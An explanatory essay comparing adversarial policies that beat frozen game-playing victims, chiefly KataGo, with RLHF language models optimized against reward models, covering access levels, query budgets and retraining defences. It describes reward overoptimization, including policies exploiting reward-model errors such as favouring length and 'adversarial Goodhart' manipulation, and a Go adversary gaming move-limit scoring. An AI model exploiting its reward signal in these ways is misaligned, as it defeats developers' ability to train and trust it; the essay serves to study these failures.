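# Access and query budgets: adversaries in games compared with language models trained by RLHF

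## Two kinds of attacker and the access each has

Many machine-learning systems learn by trial and error against a second system whose behavior stays fixed. In a two-player game, researchers can train one program, the adversary, to beat a particular opponent, the victim, by having it play that opponent repeatedly. Similarly, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard part of chatbot training, a language model learns to write responses that earn high scores from a reward model, a separate network that takes the place of human judges. In both settings, the learner may learn to exploit errors in the system it trains against.

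In the best-known game example, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They held KataGo fixed and trained an adversary on games against it. The adversary learned to win nearly all of these games by drawing KataGo into blunders. It loses to amateur players, so it had learned very little about Go beyond how to beat KataGo.

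For RLHF, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were usually the better ones in the examples that people judged, a reward model fitted to those judgments may score length itself highly. A language model trained on those scores will then write longer answers well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized models write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

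*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, treats the reward model in RLHF as a "helper" that the main system may exploit, and takes the Go result as a reason to expect that helpers will be exploitable. The essay points out that the adversary in RLHF may simply be gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights to increase reward.

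### How RLHF builds its target

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow requests, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on example answers. Three steps follow.

First, the model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person's choice of the better one serves as a label.

Second, developers fit the reward model to the labels. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a complete response into a single number. The usual recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, is the Bradley-Terry model of preference. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

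$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimize $-\log P$ for the response the person chose. This loss is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so the network learns mostly from pairs it ranks wrongly.

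The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score would not change the result. The labels therefore determine score differences only among the kinds of response that people compared. The reward model still returns a score for any text, but it has to extrapolate when the text is unlike anything a labeler saw.

Third, the language model, now called the policy, trains in a loop that involves no people. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

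Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as, measured by KL divergence. To estimate the divergence, they sample responses from the new policy, compute how many times more probable each one is under the new policy than under the original model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Zero means that the two models behave identically, and one nat means that the new policy's responses are typically about 2.7 times as probable under the new policy as under the original. The penalty is heavy when a policy writes things that the original model would almost never write. KL divergence does not measure harm. Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL, and that a large drift may have no bearing on the reward.

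Best-of-n also optimizes against a reward model, but without any training. The unchanged model draws n responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Lambert mentions that the more expensive tiers of chat products often use related techniques, which spend extra computation on a single question. Best-of-n needs n reward scores per prompt, and no score influences the next draw. If the original model would write some response once in a million tries, a hundred draws will almost certainly miss it, however highly the reward model would rate it. Reinforcement learning is less limited because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced, so many small updates can make a once-rare kind of response common.

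### White-box, gray-box and black-box access

Computer security has long classified attackers by what they can see of the target. Machine learning researchers have borrowed its vocabulary, but they define the terms in different ways. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines them in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) offers another set of definitions for people who inspect AI systems from outside.

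| Source | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Attacking a victim not seen in training is an extreme case | Can run the victim's network on any input, without its weights | Direct access to the weights |
| NIST | Little or no knowledge of the system, but possibly the ability to query it | Partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights | Full knowledge, including the training data |
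| *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* | Can choose inputs and study outputs | Some view of the internals, such as activations or sampling probabilities | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune |
| *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* | General knowledge of how the target might work | Can query the target | Weights and source code |

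The FAR.AI essay uses "gray-box" for the access of an attacker who can only send queries and read the answers, while NIST calls this "black-box" access. For comparing games with RLHF, the most useful definitions are close to those of Wang and colleagues. An attacker with white-box access can see the target's weights. An attacker with gray-box access can run the target's network on any input but can't see the weights, and one with black-box access can see only the target's behavior.

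On that scale the Go adversary has gray-box access. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, using KataGo's own network to estimate KataGo's replies. This lets it test KataGo on positions that never arise in a real game. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this kind of access. But the adversary had to start from random weights, because copying KataGo's would have required white-box access.

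Other game experiments gave adversaries different levels of access. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against simulated robots in contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. Those adversaries had black-box access, meaning they could see the victim's actions but not its internal workings. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) describes adversaries that also observe the target's internal activations, in a football game and against a small text generator. It calls this white-box access, although activations without weights would count as gray-box access by the auditors' definitions. It found that seeing the activations helped the adversaries locate weaknesses.

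An RLHF policy has close to black-box access. It normally receives one number for each complete response it writes to a prompt the developer chose. It cannot submit arbitrary text for scoring, whereas the Go adversary can submit any position. But a graded score carries more information than a win or a loss, because the algorithm can use even a slight difference in score between similar responses to determine which way to adjust the policy.

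The developer has the reward model's weights and could use them to search directly for high-scoring text. Ordinary RLHF doesn't do this, though some developers copy those weights into the network that predicts reward during training. This gives the training process a little information from the reward model's weights, even though the policy never reads them. Calling RLHF "black-box" is therefore accurate only for the policy, whose access can be much narrower than the developer's.

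### What the word "access" runs together

Visibility is only one part of access. Two optimizers with the same view of a target can have very different chances of success, depending on whether the target changes, how many queries they may make and what each query costs. NIST's taxonomy partly separates visibility from these other factors, since it lists the ability to send queries as a capability and covers knowledge of the system under another heading.

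A frozen target is a victim or reward model whose weights do not change while an optimizer works against it. Gleave and colleagues justify assuming a frozen victim by arguing that engineers of safety-critical systems validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Freezing also simplifies the mathematics. Once the victim's policy is fixed, its responses become part of the rules that determine the game's next state, so the two-player game becomes a one-player problem for the adversary.

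A reward model has the same role in RLHF. Lambert describes it as replacing the environment that supplies rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning. The two settings can also share an algorithm. Both Gleave and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for updating a policy in small steps. The two problems therefore have much the same form as long as the target stays frozen.

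The resemblance weakens over longer periods. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production RLHF is rarely a single pass, and developers keep updating both the preference data and the reward models. The reward model therefore stays fixed only within a round of training. Updates between rounds give people a chance to correct errors that the policy has begun to exploit, though the FAR.AI essay warns that exploitation may outpace correction.

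The targets are also trained differently before they are frozen. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have already exposed the easy exploits. A reward model fitted once to a fixed set of labels has had no opponent, so its first weaknesses are presumably easier to find.

A query budget limits how many requests the optimizer may make to the target. The number means little unless the report says whether a query is a whole game, a single call to the victim's network, a reward score or a human label. One game of Go, for example, can involve a great many network calls. In RLHF, the important distinction is between scores and labels, which count against different budgets. The developer collects labels, mostly before the policy's training begins, and uses them to train the reward model. That model then scores the policy's outputs, so the policy could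 receive millions of scores without any new human judgments.

**Cost per query.** Lambert estimates that in 2026 one piece of human preference data costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a judgment from a leading AI model costs less than one cent. At those prices, $100,000 buys at most about 100,000 human labels, or more than ten million AI labels. Human labels are also slow to collect. In Lambert's example of a small contract, worth roughly $500,000, the data arrives in weekly batches over six weeks. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, and AI labels are the reverse. This difference matters for exploitation because collecting more labels averages out noise but does not remove bias.

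Computing a reward score takes only one pass through a network that the developer already owns, but querying the people whose judgments it approximates is expensive. Go doesn't have this problem, because finishing a game and counting the points takes only computation and determines who won.

### What each optimizer is rewarded for

The game adversary's reward depends on the actual result of the game, so training maximizes the victim's failure. Gleave and colleagues gave their adversary a positive reward at the end of a contest if it won and a negative one if it lost or tied. If a trick stops working, the adversary loses and training moves it away from that trick.

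An RLHF policy gets its reward from a stand-in for quality. Any harm to true quality is a by-product, and the policy receives no signal when it occurs. Early in training there may be no harm, since a reward model with some accuracy gives better responses higher scores. Past some point, however, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimization. Lambert considers this risk unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. The FAR.AI essay, in a table of ratings it calls subjective, gives RLHF a "high" incentive to exploit the helper but only a "medium" ability to do so. The incentive is high because the helper's output is the training signal.

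None of this requires the policy to be deliberately deceptive. Gao and colleagues' answer-length example needs only a reward model that has extended a pattern too far and an optimizer that increases the score. They reserve the term "adversarial Goodhart" for a policy that actively manipulates its reward model. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They thought the GPT-3 models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for such strategies, but warned that more capable models might behave differently.

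The difference in aim also affects which errors are exposed. A reward model can score a bad response too high or a good one too low. Training pulls the policy toward overrated responses and away from underrated ones, so an excellent style of answer that the reward model undervalues may disappear, and the training scores would not show the loss. Even among the overrated responses, a policy reaches only those that its starting point, feedback and query budget allow. A game adversary has limits too, but any losing blunder by the victim helps it win.

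## Game experiments: training an adversary against a frozen victim

### Simulated robots

In the robot contests run by Gleave and colleagues, the adversary's black-box access came with no limit on how often it could observe the victim's actions. The simulator works out the next state $s'$ from the current state $s$ and both robots' actions, $a_\alpha$ for the adversary and $a_\nu$ for the victim. A frozen victim always draws its action from the same distribution $\pi_\nu$:

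$$s' \sim T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

The contest is therefore a one-player problem with partly hidden rules. Even an attacker who knows the simulator perfectly doesn't know the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$, so the adversary has to use queries to discover it by playing.

Each training run lasted 20 million timesteps, where a timestep is one instant at which both robots act. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps against old versions of their opponents, so one run used only 1.5% to 3% as much experience. This slightly understates the training used, because Gleave and colleagues report the best of five runs with different random seeds for each victim. The five runs total 100 million timesteps, which is still only 7% to 15% of the victim's training. They had also tried about 100 settings of the learning algorithm beforehand.

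The attack worked best in the game You Shall Not Pass, where a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A blocker trained in the ordinary way won 47% of the time. The adversary won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner, whose inputs include the positions of the blocker's joints, responded with bad moves. To confirm that these inputs caused the losses, Gleave and colleagues replaced them with a fixed reading of a typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time but lost more often to the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of the time.

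The results in Sumo Humans were weaker. A sumo wrestler loses if it falls over, so the adversary couldn't win by lying down and instead learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary trained opponents did. Gleave and colleagues suspected that the attack depends on how much of the victim's input the adversary can safely vary, and they found humanoid victims easier to attack than four-legged ones with fewer joints to observe. If that pattern holds outside robotics, reward models would be vulnerable, since an RLHF policy writes every word of the response they score.

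Odd behavior alone was rarely enough to beat the victim. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in sumo and in You Shall Not Pass. They won 30% to 50% in the penalty shootout, so an adversary's success there is less impressive. In most of these contests, then, the adversary needed its 20 million timesteps of feedback to find the specific odd behavior that worked.

### How the Go attack works

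The robots were worse at their sports than people are, which left open whether a much stronger victim would withstand an adversary. KataGo, a Go program, was a harder target. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The game ends after two passes in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

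KataGo combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses those outputs to explore continuations one position at a time. The number of positions it examines before a move is its number of visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at the level of a weak professional without search. With more than 128 visits, it is superhuman.

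The attack adapts KataGo's own training method. Normally KataGo plays against itself and learns from both sides' moves. In victim-play, the adversary plays against a frozen KataGo and learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to beat KataGo, not imitate it. The adversary chooses each move with a 600-visit search. Its network then trains to predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games, and the improved network guides the search in the next batch of games.

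The search itself needed the most important change. To look ahead, a program has to predict its opponent's replies, and in self-play it can use its own network for that. Here this would predict badly, because the adversary and KataGo play nothing alike. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the two players' turns differently inside the search. When it is the adversary's turn at a position $x$, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

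$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimate of the adversary's prospects after that move, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the probability that the adversary's network gives the move, and $S$ is the number of positions examined so far beyond a given point. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between a term that favors moves with high average estimates and a term that favors promising moves that the search has rarely examined. At KataGo's turns, the search uses KataGo's network instead.

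The adversary can predict KataGo's replies in two ways during its search. The sampled version draws a reply from the KataGo network's move probabilities, which is accurate when KataGo plays without search but underestimates it when it looks ahead. The recursive version runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's simulated turns, which predicts KataGo properly but multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. An early adversary trained against KataGo without search won 15% of games with the sampled version and 88% with the recursive version when KataGo used 8 visits.

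Simulating KataGo with fewer visits than it actually uses takes less compute and captures some of this gain. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which the adversary had thrown away a won game against KataGo at a million visits. Simulating KataGo with 10 visits was enough to find the right move in two of them, and 100 visits were enough in a third position. The last one needed 100,000 visits.

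A network that starts with random weights loses practically every game against a strong KataGo, so it learns almost nothing from the results. It can still learn a little from lost games, because KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict details such as who ends up owning each point. But Wang and colleagues relied mainly on a curriculum, a sequence of opponents of increasing strength. Their longest curriculum began with an early KataGo network no bigger than the adversary's and went through 11 networks from oldest to newest. It then kept the newest network and increased its search in steps, up to 131,072 visits. The adversary moved to the next opponent when it was winning more than half its games, or three quarters in the later stages.

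The curriculum used more access than the official threat model granted, since gray-box access to the newest KataGo doesn't include its older versions. Wang and colleagues had the old networks only because the KataGo project publishes its whole training history. They could also weaken KataGo by reducing its search. A company that sells access to a finished model doesn't have to offer older versions or a way to weaken the model. An RLHF policy has less need for a curriculum, because it starts from a model that already writes passable answers and it gets a graded score for each one.

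### What each budget bought

The exploit that needed the least compute took 20.4 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. The adversary occupies one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board. KataGo passes, as if the game were won, and the adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under the scoring rules in use, KataGo gets no credit for areas that still contain the adversary's stones, so it loses.

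This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, while its true win rate was 1.2%. KataGo had trained on the rules used in these games, and Wang and colleagues had switched off the features that make it stop once the result is obvious, as people often do. Both facts count against the suggestion from some observers that KataGo was just following human etiquette.

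The trick stopped working, however, once KataGo searched 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues also wrote a simple patch that prevents KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

The researchers repeated the attack on the patched KataGo, and training produced a much more durable attack. The new adversary builds a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's win estimate usually stays above 99% until a move or so before the capture, although a beginner could often see the danger. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network effectively counts the ring's liberties repeatedly as information travels around the loop, and so rates the group as very safe.

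| Exploit | GPU-days | Share of KataGo's training compute | Games played | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing trick | 20.4 | 0.13% | about 92,000 | 99.9% without search |
| Cyclic attack, partly trained | 750 | 4.7% | not given | 64.6% at 4,096 visits |
| Cyclic attack, further trained | 1,206 | 7.6% | not given | 94% at 4,096 visits |
| Cyclic attack, final | 2,223 | 14.0% | 1.01 million | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |

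The shares in the table are probably a bit high. A follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), recalculated KataGo's training compute to allow for the deeper search it used in later years. The new figure is 21,681 GPU-days instead of 15,881, which lowers the final adversary's share from 14% to 10% and the others in proportion.

The cyclic attack's training budget looks much larger when measured in compute than in games. The attack took 11 times as many games as the passing trick but 109 times as much compute, because late in the curriculum KataGo was searching tens of thousands of positions before each move. KataGo had trained on 56.6 million games. The final adversary used less than 2% as many games as KataGo but 10% to 14% as much compute.

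A bigger budget alone does not explain the better exploit. The unpatched KataGo also had the cyclic weakness, and the final adversary won 97.3% of games against it at 4,096 visits. But the passing trick is far easier to find, and further training does little to change an adversary that already wins 99.9% of its games. Wang and colleagues reached the cyclic weakness only after they patched KataGo against the passing trick.

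In the second run, however, the exploit changed as training went on. An expert player who reviewed sampled games found no consistent strategy at first, only captures that KataGo's early networks had misjudged. According to Tseng and colleagues, the adversary first beat the newest KataGo without search after 164 GPU-days. Around then, it was luring KataGo into building one huge group with few liberties, usually not a ring, and this method failed almost completely at 4,096 visits. The ring exploit appeared somewhat later and took far longer to work against deep search.

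Late in training, the adversary was setting traps that KataGo had to look further ahead to see. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins against a KataGo with less search to 25 wins by the fully trained adversary against KataGo at 10 million visits. The fatal mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in the first set and 8.4 moves before it in the second. The last thousand GPU-days of training may have produced this change, since the win rate at 4,096 visits barely moved over that period.

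KataGo still lost most games when it was given much more search. The final adversary, still using 600 visits, won 82% of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, a setting at which one move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from lost games and gave KataGo a billion visits to find the saving move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

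### Attacking with less access

The cyclic adversary had trained only against KataGo, so its games against other programs test how well the attack works on a target it has never queried. Its search still simulated KataGo's replies, so it constantly mispredicted its new opponents' moves. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), both running at strengths that Wang and colleagues consider superhuman. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs.

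A person could transfer the attack to other Go programs much better than the adversary could. An expert Go player on Wang and colleagues' team studied the adversary's game records and then played without any computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine stones at the start. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the cyclic attack on several more programs. A human attacker can understand the idea of a ring and adapt it to whatever the opponent does, whereas training had fitted the adversary's network closely to KataGo.

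But these cases used a weakness that someone had already found with gray-box access. Finding it was harder. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the ring.

Later attacks were harder to copy, which suggests that they depended more on access. Tseng and colleagues had the same expert imitate three newer adversaries. He reproduced one on his third attempt, against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Another took him more than 20 attempts at only 512 visits, and he suspected that the adversary exploited blind spots too subtle to pick up from game records. He reproduced the last against KataGo without search, but failed at 256 visits and above.

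An attacker who can only watch a program play could also train a network to imitate it, and then search against the imitation. Wang and colleagues considered this option but didn't test it. They point out that imitating the victim took tens of millions of timesteps in earlier work on simulated robots, and they expected it to take more in Go.

DeepMind researchers had developed much the same gray-box attack independently. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, wanted a way to measure a program's worst case. Game theorists define a strategy's exploitability by how much it loses to the best possible counter-strategy, called the best response. If $v^*$ is the result that perfect play guarantees, and $b(\pi)$ is the best response to a strategy $\pi$, the loss is

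$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

Computing $b(\pi)$ exactly requires searching the whole game tree, which is infeasible for Go because it has roughly $10^{170}$ positions. Timbers and colleagues instead train an opponent by reinforcement learning, using a search that queries the victim's policy. The amount this opponent wins is a lower bound on what a perfect opponent would win.

In small games, the bound can be compared with the exact value. Opponents trained with neural networks achieved between 86% and 97% of the exact value in Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, and in Liar's Dice. In a larger poker game, the method got 99% of the exact value against a player that acts at random, but only 69% against one that always calls. An older method with hand-written poker rules got 99% against that second player. So a failed attack can miss a good deal of exploitability, even in a very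 simple victim.

In Go, they attacked a copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design KataGo follows. Wang and colleagues report that the trained opponent won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. AlphaZero at 800 visits is probably somewhere between a strong professional and slightly superhuman, which makes it a much weaker victim than KataGo at 4,096 visits. Both attacks used the sampled form of search and a curriculum of rising visits, but only Wang and colleagues also trained against older and newer versions of the victim and patched the first exploit to look for another.

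Timbers and colleagues point out that a chess program that always resigns and a brilliant one with a single obscure flaw can have the same exploitability, since a perfect opponent always beats both. They propose looking at how much training an opponent needs to find the flaw. KataGo's passing error took very little training to find and its trouble with rings took much more, though a perfect opponent could exploit either one every time.

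### Retraining the victim

Assuming a frozen victim is convenient for an attacker, but KataGo's developers soon began training it against the attack. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, which Wu had picked by hand from the adversary's games. Within about five months, the original adversary's win rate against KataGo without search had fallen from 100% to 5.9%, and it won none of 400 games against the new KataGo with search.

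Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the retrained networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but in a different part of the board. Its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%. By a rough extrapolation, Wang and colleagues estimated that reaching a 90% win rate against the new network would take around 10,000 GPU-days. The weakness remained after retraining, but exploiting it took several times more compute.

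That extrapolation may have been too pessimistic for the attacker. Tseng and colleagues attacked a May 2024 network that had been through almost five times as much of this training. They started from the adversary that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned and trained it for only 293 more GPU-days. It then won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The new version builds an unusually large, oblong ring. Including the compute spent on its predecessors, it used 9% as much compute as its victim.

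Against a December 2023 network, they also found an exploit that does not involve rings. This "gift" adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly offers it two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000.

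This run also went wrong when the adversary learned to drag out many of its games until they reached a move limit, at which point the software scored the board as it stood. Tseng and colleagues worried that it might be credited with wins in games it would have lost if play had continued. Counting every such game as a loss cut the share of games that reached the limit from 59% to 22%, and a penalty worse than an ordinary loss cut it to zero. So even in Go, where the rules decide who won, the training reward can be an imperfect measure of the real result, a problem familiar to people who train language models.

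When KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and another new cyclic attack to the training data, both attacks stopped working. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of its games, then won none of 200. Gleave and colleagues had seen the same pattern with robots, where a victim retrained against one adversary resisted it, but a new attack then beat it in a different way.

Repeating this often enough might make a victim robust, and Tseng and colleagues tried nine rounds. In each round they first trained the victim, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then trained the adversary against the improved victim. The victims learned quickly. The last one beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, losing only a few percent of those games at 256 visits.

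The next adversary, trained in a final and longer round, won 59% of its games against the victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, though it had never trained against more than 512. Its total compute, including that of all its predecessors, was 26% of the victim's. Each round had produced a slightly different ring, with a larger or smaller group inside it or a new location on the board. A person who can handle one of these rings can handle them all, but the victim seems to have learned to handle each variant more or less separately.

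Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. At first sight this favors the defender. The ratio varied enormously between rounds, though, from about 4 to 1 in the first to about 150 to 1 in the fourth, and the two sides had different jobs. A victim had to learn to beat one fixed opponent, while an adversary had to find something new that worked. A defender who trains this way must also pay for the attacks, because the victim can't learn from an exploit that nobody has found. An outside attacker needs only one that the defender missed. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favors attackers, and they name cheaper ways of generating attacks as one of the main things defenders need. (Retrained reward models raise a similar problem, with the added cost of new human labels.)

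The researchers also tested whether KataGo's network design was to blame. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods and might therefore miss that a long chain of stones closes on itself. They trained a new Go program around a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without further training. After 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. This leaves self-play as a likely cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself has few chances to learn to recognize a ring of stones.

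### Starting weights and curriculum

Budget and access don't fully explain which weakness an adversary finds. The same method, run against the same or a similar victim, led to different exploits depending on the adversary's initial weights.

| Starting weights | Victim | Exploit found | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Patched 2022 KataGo | Ring capture | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| An early KataGo network | Patched 2022 KataGo | Standoffs in which KataGo should pass | Not given; loses to the unpatched KataGo |
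| The victim's own weights | 2022 KataGo | None within 50 million training steps | No improvement |
| Early checkpoint of the cyclic adversary | December 2023 KataGo | Gift of two stones | 91% at 512 visits |
| Early checkpoint of the cyclic adversary | Ninth-round victim | Ring with many capturable stones around it | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Finished cyclic adversary | Ninth-round victim | Ring, after several opening passes | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 |
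| Eighth-round adversary | Ninth-round victim | Ring around a very small group | 59% at 4,096 visits |

The exploit in the second row exists only because of the patch. In some corners of the board, whichever player moves first harms their own position, so the right choice is to pass. The patched KataGo was not allowed to pass there, so it destroyed its own position. Wang and colleagues came across this weakness when they started the adversary's training from the weights of an early KataGo network instead of random weights. Those weights already contained some ordinary Go skill, which may be why training led to a different exploit.

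The attempt with the victim's own weights is the more surprising one, since copying them takes white-box access. Tseng and colleagues saw no rise in the win rate over 50 million training steps, by which point their other runs had clearly improved. They can't exclude that it would have come later. Still, Wang and colleagues had argued from the start that random weights would encourage the adversary to explore, while a copy of KataGo would tend to become a slightly better KataGo. Having more access did not help when the attacker used it this way. (An attacker with the weights could also compute directly how to change KataGo's outputs, which neither team tried.)

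Two of the adversaries listed for the ninth-round victim did not train against any victim from rounds one to eight. One started from the early checkpoint, which could beat KataGo without search but had not yet discovered the ring. It needed less than 5% of the victim's compute to win 81% of games at 512 visits. It then stalled, with a win rate of 4% at 4,096 visits after 1,401 GPU-days. The other started from the finished cyclic adversary and stalled at almost the same level.

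An adversary can win at high visit counts without access to the victim's training history. The large-ring adversary trained on a single KataGo network, with only the number of visits changing, and it beat that network even at 65,536 visits. The eighth-round adversary, by contrast, had faced each earlier version of the victim in turn, and its successor kept winning at visit counts far beyond those it trained on. Tseng and colleagues consider two explanations for that result. One is access to the victim's training history, which Wang and colleagues also had, and the simpler one is that this adversary used much more compute.

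Training against old checkpoints did not always help. In the fourth of the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary for about 420 GPU-days against an intermediate version of the victim, but it then won only 5% of games against the real victim at 64 visits. Starting again with the real victim at 4 visits worked better, and they dropped intermediate versions from later rounds. For an adversary that already plays well, being able to weaken the victim's search seems to matter more than having its earlier checkpoints. The published checkpoints may matter more when the adversary starts from nothing, as in the original attack, but neither study ran that attack without them.

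A stalled adversary is therefore hard to interpret. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly began to beat KataGo at high visits, so the two adversaries that stalled at 4,096 visits might have done the same with more training, or might never have improved. Their failure didn't mean that the victim was safe at that depth, since the ninth-round adversary beat the same victim in 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

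## Training records: how often reward models and people are queried

The Go studies measure their attacks in games and GPU-days. Reports on RLHF rarely give a total number of queries, but many give the settings from which to calculate it. In each training step, the policy writes one or more responses to every prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores each response once. The total is therefore

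$$\text{reward calls} = \text{training steps} \times \text{prompts per step} \times \text{responses per prompt}$$

A run with 1,000 steps, 512 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt makes 1,000 × 512 × 16 = 8,192,000 reward calls. This count doesn't depend on the number of labels, so a longer run needs no new labels.

"Batch size" can mean the number of prompts or the number of responses, so it is easy to miscount reward model queries. With 16 responses per prompt, the two counts differ by a factor of 16. Counting gradient updates can also give the wrong total, because PPO may split a batch of responses into smaller parts and update the policy on each part, but the reward model still scores each response only once.

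### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. Each policy trained for 256,000 episodes, where an episode is one response to one prompt. At 512 episodes per batch, that makes 500 steps and 256,000 calls to the reward model. The run had about 31,000 distinct prompts, so each one came up roughly eight times.

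The labels are harder to count. The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, and for each one a labeler ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of $K$ responses implies $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise labels, or 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. People therefore ranked between 133,000 and 299,000 responses, and their rankings imply between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairwise labels, less any ties. But the pairs from one ranking overlap, so a person who ranks nine responses makes far fewer than 36 independent judgments. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they had to process all the pairs from one prompt together.

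So in a single run the reward model scored about as many responses as people had ranked, although the common picture is of a policy getting millions of scores from a reward model trained on a few thousand labels. The reward model's scores and the human rankings differed more in which responses they covered. People had mostly ranked the output of models trained only on example answers, with some from earlier RLHF policies. Nobody ranked anything during the 500 steps, so people didn't judge whatever new habits the policy was picking up.

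OpenAI used one reward model to train policies of three sizes, each with and without extra updates on ordinary text. Each of the six runs made 256,000 calls to the reward model, about 1.5 million in total, and none required new labels. Each policy started afresh, so it could exploit only what it found in its own calls.

### Open training runs from 2025 and 2026

The largest total among recent runs with published settings comes from Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia trained a reward model with 72 billion parameters on 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 came from two public datasets of human judgments. Nvidia generated the rest by pairing a good response from a weaker model with a bad one from a stronger model that was given a slightly off-topic version of the prompt.

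The RLHF stage ran for about 800 steps with a batch size of 128 and eight responses per prompt. If the batch size counts prompts, this comes to 819,200 reward calls, or about 10 per preference pair and 18 per human label. (If it counts responses, the total is only 102,400.)

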